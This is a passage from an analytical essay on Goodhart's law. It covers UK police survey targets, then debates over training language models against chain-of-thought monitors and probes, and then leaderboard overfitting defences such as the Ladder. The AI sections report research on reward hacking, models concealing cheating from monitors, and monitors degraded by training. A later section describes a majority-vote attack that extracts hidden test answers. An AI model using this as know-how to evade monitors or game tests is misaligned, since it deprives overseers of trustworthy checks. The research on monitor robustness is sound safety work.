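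The experiment has limits. The newsletter wards started from a lower level, the last interviews took place only seven weeks after delivery, and Hohl and colleagues could not separate the effect of what the newsletter said from the effect of receiving one. Because the national survey runs all year and a force didn't know who would be interviewed, it would have had to keep sending newsletters to everybody to keep the benefit. But the experiment establishes that a force could raise this kind of score within weeks by telling people about work it had already done.

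The Home Office encouraged forces to do this. It commissioned a review to help them raise their scores, in which Rix and colleagues listed four things that worked: neighbourhood policing, good contact with residents, meetings between offenders and victims, and local newsletters. The evidence for newsletters included the London experiment. Charlton and Morton then ran 18 discussion groups in early 2010, where they asked participants the target question and what might change their answers. Their suggestions included more police appearances on radio and television.

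Whether any of this inflated the score depends on what the score was meant to show. The newsletters produced a real improvement if it was meant to show how people felt about the police, but they inflated it if it was meant to show whether the police were dealing with local problems. The UK Statistics Authority worried that the measure might come to reflect more leaflets and web pages rather than a better service, while several people it interviewed defended better communication as a goal in its own right. Both positions are reasonable. Residents may be better off for knowing what the police are doing, whereas the memorised Pythagorean triples are no use outside the exam.

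In the year to September 2008, 29% of respondents had no opinion, and some told Charlton and Morton's groups that they felt unqualified to judge or found the wording ambiguous. Persuading half of them would have been enough to reach 60%. This doesn't seem to have happened in the first year, since the share without an opinion was still 29% in the year to September 2009, while the share who disagreed had fallen from 25% to 20%.

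Police forces also could not choose who answered the survey, because they did not draw the sample, and they could not pressure the interviewers, who worked for a company under contract to the Home Office. The Home Office, however, paid for the survey, set the target and stood to gain if the police met it. The UK Statistics Authority looked into these arrangements and saw no evidence of political interference, though it relied partly on assurances from the people it interviewed.

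The Home Office used to combine the survey with police files to estimate what share of the crimes reported by victims ended up on record. In a single year the estimate fell from 77% to 64% for burglary and from 53% to 44% for robbery. Patrick alleges that the Home Office stopped publishing these estimates in 2006, once it was clear that they were falling. His only evidence of the motive is the timing. If he is right, the ministry did not change the survey's answers but withheld a comparison that would have embarrassed the police.

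### Surveys that forces ran themselves

The police also had a second kind of survey, in which they partly controlled who was asked. Since 1993 every force in England and Wales had surveyed people who had used its services, and the results fed into the same performance frameworks as the national survey. *User Satisfaction Surveys* (Langmead-Jones and Hallam, 2016) describes how these surveys worked by the end. Each force telephoned a sample of victims of burglary, violent crime, vehicle crime and hate crime, asked how satisfied they were and sent the results to the Home Office every quarter. Most forces hired a commercial company to run the survey, while others ran it themselves or paid another force to do it.

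National guidance let forces leave out certain victims, notably vulnerable people and those under 16. There are decent reasons not to telephone a traumatised or very young victim, but someone had to decide who counted as vulnerable, and the force being assessed could influence that decision. Langmead-Jones and Hallam report that forces had interpreted the guidance differently, so anyone comparing their results should be very cautious. They also write that the emphasis on ranking forces had created "perverse incentives in both surveying and service provision".

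Cuffing could have affected these surveys too. Forces probably drew their samples from their own crime records, which would have left out victims whose reports officers had refused to record. Those victims were presumably among the least satisfied. The national survey could still reach them because it sampled households.

Langmead-Jones and Hallam show that forces had an opportunity and a motive to drop unhappy victims from the surveys, but they give no example of a force that did so and no estimate of how much the exclusions changed any score. They also report that the forces had little faith in the results. Given six options for the future of the surveys, no force chose to keep the existing requirement, with or without refreshed guidance, and most wanted to replace it with a duty to seek victims' views and show how they had used them. Curtis (2015), in *The use of targets in policing*,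 had already recommended that the Home Office consider making the returns voluntary or changing which crimes they covered. She also found that some supervisors were still setting numerical targets for their own staff five years after the last national targets had ended.

### Judging one force by a national survey

Critics objected that the Home Office was using a survey designed to describe England and Wales as a whole to judge 42 or 43 separate organisations. This objection was unrelated to manipulation. *Not Fit for Purpose!* (Feilzer, 2009), published two months after the confidence target was announced, called the practice an "(ab-)use" of the survey in its subtitle.

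The survey's sample was too small to track a single force's progress reliably from year to year. It conducted about 46,000 interviews in 2008/09, or about 1,070 per force if spread evenly over 43 forces. If 46% of those interviewed in a force agree with the statement, sampling error alone is about plus or minus 3 points for the force's annual score and 4 points for the change from one year to the next. The real uncertainty was probably larger, because surveys of this kind usually cluster their interviews in selected neighbourhoods to save on travel. A force that had to gain 12 points by March 2012 needed between three and four points a year, so sampling error could hide a full year's progress or show progress where there was none. A 12-point gain over the full period would have been clear.

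The sampling noise also affected the targets. Some of the lowest-scoring forces will have had a baseline sample that understated their true score, so they could expect to gain a little in the next survey without improving. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. It was a minor problem, since the baselines ranged from 38% to 54% and most of that spread must have reflected real differences between forces.

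The wording also caused problems, because a chief constable's score depended on what people thought of "the police and local council". Charlton and Morton found that people judged their council largely on services such as housing and waste collection, so poor waste collection could, in principle, lower the police's score. The UK Statistics Authority noted that a postal survey for local government and the forces' own telephone surveys asked similar questions but were getting different answers, probably because the wording, surrounding questions and method differed. The other surveys therefore could not easily be used to check the confidence score. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police, still regards the crime survey as the best national source on public perceptions of the police, but says that most of these trends are not available for individual forces, because only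 some respondents answer the questions on policing.

### No sign that forces gamed the national survey

There seems to be no published evidence that any force manipulated the national survey. The complaints are about police records. Several people told the UK Statistics Authority that targets distorted the recording of crime. Patrick's submission, which is almost entirely about gaming, describes cuffing, downgraded offences and policies that treated robbery victims as probable liars, but it doesn't describe any tampering with the survey.

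This silence is only moderately reassuring, since nobody appears to have looked very hard and the confidence target was short-lived. The evidence for the survey's crime counts is better. In January 2013 two statisticians at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Flatley and Bradley, compared trends in the survey with trends in police records for similar crimes. As Patrick quotes them, the pattern suggested that officers had gradually stopped following the 2002 recording standard and were leaving a growing number of reported crimes out of their records. They listed pressure from targets as one possible cause, alongside the end of independent audits, poor training and tight budgets. A national audit of crime recording by police inspectors in 2011 had found little to worry about.

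Ten years after ministers first made the survey's burglary figure a target, the survey could still expose a fault in police records that an inspection had missed. The police records fit Campbell's law well, but the survey's crime counts don't, most likely because forces could influence them only by preventing crime. The case that the confidence score stayed independent is weaker. Forces could raise it through publicity, which was cheap and officially recommended, and nobody has measured how much of the four-point rise came from that.

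### Moving the statistics out of the Home Office

The reforms that followed were mainly a response to public distrust of crime figures, and only partly to targets. One review had already proposed giving the figures to an independent body. The UK Statistics Authority disagreed in May 2010. It accepted that the survey could move to the Office for National Statistics with little disruption, but doubted that the public would care which government agency ran it. It also thought that statisticians inside the Home Office understood police recording better and had more influence over how ministers used the numbers. It recommended an independent board to oversee the statistics, a regular commentary by the National Statistician (the head of the government's statistical service) and renewed outside audits of police records. It estimated that the audits would cost perhaps £1 million a year, compared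 with £13–14 billion for the police.

Research Live's *ONS should take charge of British Crime Survey, says National Statistician* reports that the National Statistician, Jil Matheson, went further and advised Theresa May that ONS should take over the survey contract, compile both sets of figures and publish them. The government moved the statistics to ONS, and the survey became the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Patrick thinks the move prompted the 2013 comparison. The police figures still reach ONS through the Home Office.

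The survey's main problem since then has been getting people to take part. In 2010 the UK Statistics Authority cited a response rate of 76%. ONS gives a provisional rate of 48% for the year to March 2026, though it says its own review found little effect on the reliability of the crime estimates. The survey lost its official accreditation in July 2022 because of concerns about quality, and Humpherson (2024), in *Accreditation of the estimates from the Crime Survey for England and Wales*, restored it from October 2024. Humpherson, in *Review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics*, also credits police forces with significant improvements in recording since 2014.

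Police figures can still mislead when nobody is gaming them. The National's *Robbery, harassment and fraud rise across England and Wales* (2026) reports that recorded robberies rose by 10% in the year to March 2026. Robberies of personal property fell by 9%, but robberies of businesses almost doubled, mainly because police had new instructions to record violent or threatening shop thefts as robbery. The survey's estimate of total crime showed no significant change, but it is little help in interpreting the rise in robberies because a household survey doesn't count crimes against shops.

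The Labour government elected in 2024 made public confidence a political promise again, pledging to raise confidence in the police "to its highest levels". Full Fact's *Is the government on course to raise confidence in the police* (2026) uses the survey to judge the government's progress, but relies on a different question from the one behind the 2009 target. On this measure, confidence peaked at 79% in the year to March 2016, well after the target had ended, and was 67% in both 2024/25 and 2025/26.

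## Selecting with a check and training on it

Ministers decided how to use the crime survey and police forces had to respond, but developers of language models decide how strongly to optimize for their own tests. They can train several models and keep one that passes, or train one model until it passes. Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2025 that a test can be valuable for choosing between models but nearly worthless for training one.

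### Keeping a model that passes

The 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an example from MacDermott. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, meaning one that pursues the aims its developers intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. She has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. She picks ideas at random, tests each finished model and discards the ones that fail. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model she keeps has a 50% chance of being aligned.

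Suppose she instead builds the test into training and penalises the model for failing. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, so that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes. Training then needs to make only a small adjustment for a misaligned model to pass. Nearly every model passes, aligned or not, and the chance of alignment falls back to about 10%.

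Both results come from Bayes' rule. If $p$ is the share of models that are aligned, and $a$ and $m$ are the pass rates of aligned and misaligned models, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)m}.$$

There is a slide between the two results. With $p = 0.1$ and $a = 0.9$, the chance changes as follows when training raises $m$:

| Share of misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
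|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

Most of the loss comes early. The chance falls by 17 percentage points when $m$ goes from 10% to 20%, but by only 7 when $m$ goes from 50% to 90%. A little training on a good check can therefore lower the chance more than a lot of further training on a check that is already half spoiled.

Selection requires training more models. Only 18% of the models in the example pass, so the developer has to train between five and six, on average, to get one she can keep. She may be able to afford this for small models but not for the largest. If she trains on the test instead, her first model will probably pass.

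The example also holds $p$ at 10%, although penalising failures might produce more aligned models as well as more misaligned models that pass. If training on the test raises $m$ to 50%, it must also raise $p$ to about 36% to match selection. If training makes every model pass, $p$ has to reach 50%. Much of the dispute over training on monitors is about whether training mostly raises $p$ or mostly raises $m$, which can't be settled by arithmetic.

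### Objections to the example

MacDermott treats the ideas as independent, but they might all fail together, because the same community thought of them and the same facts about the problem decide whether they work. In the extreme case, either every idea works or none does, with a 10% chance that they all work. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, because the failure was evidence that nothing on the list works. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps going until a model passes will always get one, and it will be aligned one time in ten, the same rate as without testing.

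This objection is strong in the extreme case but weaker in milder ones. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work and an even chance that none do. Selecting until something passes then gives about a 35% chance of alignment, which is well short of 50% but much better than 10%. It is therefore useful to count the failures, because a pass on the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass on the twentieth.

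The figures in the example may also be too generous. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance of getting an aligned model from 1% to 2%. MacDermott accepts this. Selection can't make up for a developer's bad ideas and weak test, but training on the same test wouldn't obviously help her either. With the better test from his example, selection would raise the chance from 1% to about 8%.

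A third complaint is that developers don't pick ideas at random. They try variations on the models that scored well, so selection becomes a slow kind of training, and repeated selection on one test set can make the test less reliable. MacDermott grants this too, but thinks the problem is much smaller in practice than with direct training. It can still be large, even when the developer learns nothing from the scores. Suppose she makes five slightly different versions of each idea and keeps any version that passes, and suppose each misaligned version has an independent 10% chance of passing. About 41% of the misaligned ideas will then produce a passing model, and the chance that a passing model is aligned drops from 50% to 21%.

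Selecting with a check differs from training on it. The most general objection to this distinction is that every training objective is a proxy for what developers want, so there is no clean line between training signals and checks. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, rightly says that all model training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour. The distinction still holds, because the formula requires only the pass rate of misaligned models after whatever training they have had. The objection does show that a check may have lost some of its value before anyone deliberately trains on it. If a developer has trained a model to give answers that look good to human raters, a test of whether its answers look good will have a high $m$ from the start.

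### What a second check adds

A developer who has two checks can train on one and leave the other out of training. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. The table below gives the chance that a model is aligned if it passes both checks. Before anyone trains on it, each check passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. In the middle column, half of the misaligned models that pass the first check also pass the second.

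| How the developer uses the checks | Unrelated errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects with both | 90% | 64% | 50% |
| Trains on one, with no gain in alignment, and selects with the other | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| Trains on one, which raises the aligned share to 30%, and selects with the other | 79% | 44% | 30% |

(In the second and third rows, training has made every model pass the first check.)

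If the errors are unrelated, the second check fully makes up for the loss of the first. The developer is back at 50%, the same as if she had selected with a single untouched check.

The bottom row shows why training on some checks can be attractive. Selecting with both checks gives the best odds of getting an aligned model, but only 9% of models pass both, so the developer needs about eleven attempts. If training on one check triples the share of aligned models and the other check's errors are unrelated, she gets a model with a 79% chance of being aligned after about three attempts. With a budget for only three or four models, she might reasonably prefer that. But this advantage depends on the second check. Without it, her trained model would have a 30% chance of being aligned, and she couldn't use the first check to tell whether training had helped.

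Developers can't easily tell which column they are in. A check might look independent of another in ordinary models and then fail alongside it after training, which would be a case of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Developers can test for this directly by training against one detector, measuring the behaviour by some separate means, and seeing how well the other detectors still work. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026.

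### The dispute over training on monitors

The checks are usually monitors. Some read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Others are *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect a concept such as harmfulness or deception.

Many people who work on AI safety want developers to keep monitors out of training altogether. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. (Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.)

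Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should study the technique rather than shun it. Developers must train models to behave well in strange situations where nobody can specify good behaviour precisely, and some requirements may be easier to state in terms of a model's internal activity than in terms of its outputs. Examples are that the model acts for the right reasons, and that it doesn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He also complains of an "isolated demand for rigor". By convention, developers may train on outputs but not on chains of thought, and he sees no principled reason to forbid training on internal activity while allowing training on behaviour.

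His main argument about risk is that training tends to find the easiest change that improves the score. If a model can do its task well only by defeating the monitor, the monitor has to be very robust. But if the model can also do the task well without defeating the monitor, the monitor only has to be harder to defeat than that approach is to learn. In MacDermott's terms, training will then raise $p$ more than $m$. MacDermott's own example instead assumes that a misaligned model is always close to one that passes.

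Nanda worries less about training against a fixed probe, because he expects that developers can fit a new one afterwards and use it as a check. If they keep refitting the probe during training, he expects the method to work better but eventually to leave a model that no probe can read. He is also unsure how much there is to lose, since in February 2026 he knew of no lie detector that he trusted.

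Bronson Schoen objected in a comment that the rule against training on internal activity isn't an isolated demand for rigor, because developers need a detector that they have held out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check internal activity. A developer who trains on internal activity has nothing left to check, so if the bad behaviour seems to disappear, it may still be there in a form she can't see.

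Schoen also expected laboratories to use any method that helped them unless someone had proved that it damaged monitoring, which he called a "completely unreasonable and inverted burden of proof". He pointed out that Anthropic had originally trained on chains of thought, and that OpenAI, after publishing a paper on the risks, still did so through a method named deliberative alignment without showing that it was safe. (In the original version of that method, the grader used in the reinforcement stage did not see the reasoning.)

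Nanda replied that this argument relied heavily on the phrase "held out detector", because internal activity can be checked in many ways. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones may still work, and if a probe for one concept fails, probes for others may be fine. He added that it would be easy for outsiders to test whether a method spoils monitoring, and that doing so was a high priority.

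Nanda and Schoen agree on more than their exchange suggests. Nanda himself names the loss of a test set as the strongest concern, and Schoen doesn't claim that all detectors will fail together. They still disagree about who has to show what before a laboratory acts. Schoen has the stronger argument for models that people will rely on, because a developer who is wrong about her last remaining check will have no way to discover the mistake. But Nanda's position is better for research, since learning which checks survive training requires training against some of them.

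People also disagree about how soon any of this will matter. Nanda argued that the leading laboratories wouldn't use internal activity in training unless they expected large gains, because changing their training systems would be "a massive pain". A commenter answered that the change would take him a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that the simplest version would be only "fairly annoying".

### Dividing the checks

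*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a position between the two camps. It argues that developers should train on some proxies for good behaviour, perhaps many, and keep others only for evaluation. The held-out proxies then have to catch what the trained-on ones missed, so developers should choose proxies that fail in different ways. The bottom row of the table above shows this approach.

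The post doesn't explain how to tell in advance which proxies fail in different ways, and it describes itself as a best guess. It does point out that a check can be more or less held out. For example, a new deception probe fitted after training against an old one is technically a new check, but it has much in common with the old probe.

It also lists alternatives to penalising a model when a monitor catches it misbehaving. The developer can repair the flaw in the training task that made cheating possible, drop the example so that the model learns nothing from it, or work out which general principle the model broke and train it on that principle. The author expects these responses to put less pressure on the monitor than a penalty does. That seems right for repairing the task, because the benefit doesn't depend on whether the monitor notices the next attempt. Dropping examples is less clearly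 safe, because misconduct that the monitor misses stays in the training data and is still rewarded. If a monitor catches a model scheming against its developers, the author would usually not deploy the model, which is selection in MacDermott's sense.

### When the rewards conflict

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes in full a 2026 abstract by Kaufmann and colleagues, who offer a way to predict which kinds of training will spoil a check. They consider models that receive one reward for the final output and another that depends on the chain of thought. Before training, they classify the two rewards as *aligned*, *orthogonal* or *in conflict*. They predict that aligned rewards will make the chain of thought more useful to a monitor, conflicting rewards will make it less useful, and orthogonal rewards will not affect its usefulness.

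On a programming task where a model can earn full marks by cheating, a reward for reasoning in clear English is probably orthogonal to the marks, because an honest model and a cheating model can both write clearly. The marks conflict with a penalty for reasoning that reveals cheating, because the model can earn them most easily by cheating and can avoid the penalty by keeping the cheating out of its reasoning. If the task is so hard that the model can solve it only by working through the steps, a reward for writing out those steps is aligned with the marks.

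Kaufmann and colleagues trained models in a range of such environments and found that conflicting rewards did reduce monitorability, but were also difficult to optimise. That difficulty is mildly reassuring, because it means that training doesn't always spoil a check quickly.

In these terms, the crime survey's burglary count was an aligned target, while exam bonuses partly conflict with teaching the whole subject. But the classification depends on what the trained system can do. A reward that is aligned for a weak model, which can succeed only by reasoning openly, might not be aligned for a stronger model that can succeed without doing so.

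### Results from training on monitors and probes

Experiments so far have had mixed results. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks where it could *reward hack*, meaning earn the reward without doing what the designers wanted. They ran every experiment ten times. On the programming task, penalties from realistic monitors gave little protection, and most runs ended in reward hacking.

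They then built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, so that a monitor was right 90% or 70% of the time but its mistakes had no pattern. These monitors matched or beat realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing reward hacking and at improving task performance. This is close to a direct test of the idea that independence can matter more than accuracy. Nobody could use such a monitor in practice, because building one requires the correct answers, but it shows what designers should aim for. In tasks on medical advice and biographies, Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to design better interventions, some of which reduced reward hacking to its level before training.

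The accuracy of the check still matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a study in which the AI safety organisation FAR used lie detectors to help label training data. When the detectors caught fewer than about 70% of lies, some models went on to lie more than 85% of the time. When the detectors caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point, models lied less than 25% of the time.

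Probes have produced the most encouraging results. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a probe as a reward to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so training couldn't change the probe's score for a given text. The trained model hallucinated less. They write that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but that more optimization might reverse this.

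*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest test of what remains after such training. It reports on two models that would comply with harmful requests and a third, Qwen3-14B, that often contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Probes supplied the only alignment signal. Training against fixed probes did not bring harmful compliance down to a low level, but repeatedly updating the probes during training reduced it substantially. Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability.

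They then fitted new probes from scratch and measured the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For harmfulness, the new probes achieved between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, they achieved 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. By this measure, probes fitted after training worked about as well as those fitted before it.

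This is evidence against the strongest form of the ban, and against Nanda's fear about repeatedly updated probes, at least for training of this length. It has several limits:

- The new probes used the same training data as the old ones and mostly faced test examples of the same kind. They were therefore close relatives of the check that had been trained on, and nothing like the detector of a different kind that would best answer Schoen.
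- The models that stopped helping with harmful requests rarely refused outright. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their answers, and many of the others were garbled, especially from one model. The honesty training had no such side effect.
- Libon and colleagues chose which stage of training to examine partly by its score on the behavioural tests, so those scores are probably a little flattering. The honesty test had 100 questions, which implies a typical sampling error of about 0.05. That is too small to account for a rise of 0.16 or more.
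- They did not test the models against attacks designed for this kind of training, and they leave open what stronger optimization would do.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested a wider range of methods on image classifiers, medical scans and language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They found that training could substantially reduce unwanted behaviour while preserving performance. Newly fitted probes still worked in most settings, but the original probe did less well. In a reward hacking experiment, one version of the training suppressed the behaviour but badly damaged the original probe, and refitting the probe restored monitoring.

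They also returned to the harmfulness experiment and compared the continuously updated probes with a fixed measurement made on a frozen copy of the original model. Using the frozen copy led to less harmful behaviour at the same level of usefulness and left the trained model easier to monitor. Libon's group had found fixed probes useless, but those probes read a model that was changing during training. Together with the hallucination result, this suggests that developers should freeze the model that reads the text as well as the probe. Doing so gives the check a modest form of causal independence, because the trained model can influence the result through the text it writes but not through changes to its own internal activity.

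Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and has an obvious interest in a favourable answer. Nanda wrote his post partly in response to criticism of Goodfire for investing in this kind of training. Fel and colleagues do report the cases in which the original probe broke, and the academic group led by ETH Zurich had already reached a similar conclusion about refitted probes.

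Each of these findings relies on a separate measurement of behaviour, because the monitor used in training can't verify that the training worked. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) draw the general conclusion that a low score on such a monitor does not show that a model's behaviour has improved.

### Recovering a damaged check

A check that training has damaged may be recoverable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a programming model whose earlier training had left a chain-of-thought monitor almost useless. They trained the model further so that its reasoning carried more information about its final answer, without using feedback from any monitor. They judged its behaviour by program tests held out of training.

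| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Answers that truly solve the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating answers that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other answers that the monitor flags by mistake | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The "after" figures are averages over five runs. A less restrained version of the method raised the share of cheating answers flagged to 54.5%, but it also flagged 20.1% of the other answers.

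Both the behaviour and the check improved after the extra training, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating. Before the training, it passed cheating answers and other answers at almost the same rate, so a pass was almost no evidence that an answer was free of cheating. Afterwards, it passed about 63% of cheating answers and 96% of the others, so other answers were still only about one and a half times as likely to pass. A flag became much more informative, because the monitor was now almost ten times as likely to flag a cheating answer as any other.

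## Repeated use of benchmarks and hidden test sets

Developers can make a check less independent without ever training on it. A developer typically trains a model, looks up its score on a holdout set, changes something and tries again, without seeing any of the questions or answers. But she learns a little about the answers from each score, and she uses that knowledge to design the next model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, says the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Once people build models with earlier test scores in mind, those models "are no longer independent of the test data".

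### How scores give away the answers

Suppose a hidden test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so nobody can do better than 50% except by luck. A participant submits 400 sheets of random answers, and the organiser tells her only the total for each sheet. The totals scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the best of the 400 scores about 51.5%. The same luck inflates the score of the best of ten models. The gain from luck grows very slowly with the number of sheets, and the best of 1,600 would score only about 51.7%.

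She can do much better by using all the totals. If a sheet scores below 50%, she swaps every yes and no on it, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. Her 400 sheets then score 50.4% on average. She fills in one last sheet with the majority answer to each question. Each of the 400 sheets is barely better than guessing, but their mistakes are almost unrelated, so the last sheet scores about 56% on this test, though it would score 50% on new questions.

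With $k$ sheets and $n$ questions, the majority vote gains roughly

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

over chance, as long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$. On average, the luckiest single sheet gains at most $\sqrt{\ln k / 2n}$. Four times as many sheets therefore double the gain from voting, to more than 12 points, while the best single sheet hardly improves.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack in which the participant discards the sheets that score below half and takes a vote of the rest. In the example above, that would score between 54% and 55%. Rounding the scores prevents this only if it is coarser than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percentage point for 10,000 questions. At the time, Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places.

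The first 400 sheets do no harm by themselves. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that a test with 10,000 items gives little cause for concern if an experimenter designs all her models before she sees any score. The problem arises when she uses earlier scores to design the next model. In the example, only the last sheet depends on earlier scores, but that is enough to gain six points.

### The reusable holdout

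An honest analyst can also overfit to a holdout set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes. The attributes and labels were random and unrelated. She found attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that showed the same correlation in the holdout set, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The scores agreed because she had used the holdout set to choose the attributes.

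Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst can study the training set freely. She asks a question whose answer is an average, such as what share of examples a model classifies correctly.
2. The algorithm computes the average on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
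3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, she has overfitted the training set. The algorithm returns the holdout average with some noise added and takes one unit off a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If the noise on a reported average has scale $\sigma$, each comparison gets noise of scale $4\sigma$ and the threshold gets noise of scale $2\sigma$. The algorithm redraws the threshold noise each time it spends a unit of budget. This makes the procedure *differentially private*, meaning that replacing any one holdout item would hardly change the probability of any sequence of answers. Because the answers an analyst receives barely depend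 on any particular item, she can't use them to fit her model to those items.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance $\tau$ of the truth until the analyst has overfitted as often as her budget $B$ allows. For $m$ questions and a failure probability of $\beta$, the holdout set needs a number of items that grows like

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\sqrt{B},$$

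leaving out a factor that grows very slowly. Because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, the analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes the corresponding limit, which is that the method can handle a number of bad hypotheses proportional to at most the square of the size of the holdout set.

With the theorem's settings, keeping 400 answers within 5 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence requires more than six million holdout items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those settings for direct use. In their simulation they used looser settings, with a threshold of 4 percentage points, and the algorithm still prevented overfitting, though the accuracy it reported could be off by as much as the threshold. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst could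 still find a good classifier.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where the public leaderboard needs only the best score so far. For each participant, the organiser keeps that best score and sets a margin, and then follows a simple rule:

1. The participant submits her answers, and the organiser computes their score in private.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
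3. Otherwise the organiser repeats the previous best and says nothing about the new submission.

In the coin-flip example, suppose the margin is one percentage point and the participant's first sheet scores 50.2%. The leaderboard shows 50%, with no random noise added. It changes only when a sheet scores above 51%, which about one random sheet in 44 will do. If the leaderboard then shows 51%, the next change needs a score above 52%, which about three random sheets in 100,000 will reach. For nearly every sheet, she doesn't learn whether it scored above or below half, so she can't tell which ones to reverse.

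The proof rests on how little a participant can learn. With a margin of $\eta$, the leaderboard can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, and every other reply is a repeat. The number of possible histories is therefore small, and so is the number of models that even the cleverest participant could be led to submit. With a well-chosen margin, the error in the published best score is at most of the order of

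$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

however the participant uses the replies. Under ordinary scoring the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. No method can do better than an error of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

This guarantee is also loose. Ignoring constants, it allows an error of about 11 points for 400 submissions and 10,000 questions, more than the six points that the majority vote gains. It is more useful when there are many submissions. With a million submissions, the allowed error rises only to about 13 points, while a participant who received ordinary scores could reconstruct practically the whole answer key.

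The Ladder did better in simulation than its proof guarantees. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, comparing Kaggle's scoring with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin from the noise in the data. Kaggle's scoring quickly became badly biased, while the Ladder's bias stayed within what luck alone would produce. They also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and got nearly the same rankings as Kaggle. The differences were not statistically significant, but that contest had shown little overfitting to begin with.

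Separate scores for each participant are safe only if nobody opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts one person holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead, which avoids the problem. But the method gives honest participants no feedback on a submission that falls slightly short.

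### Less damage than researchers had feared

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost ten years: CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and the much larger ImageNet. To see the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the images from the original sources and followed the original instructions to annotators as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

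If reuse had caused these drops, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because they came from more rounds of tuning on the same images. They generally lost less:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
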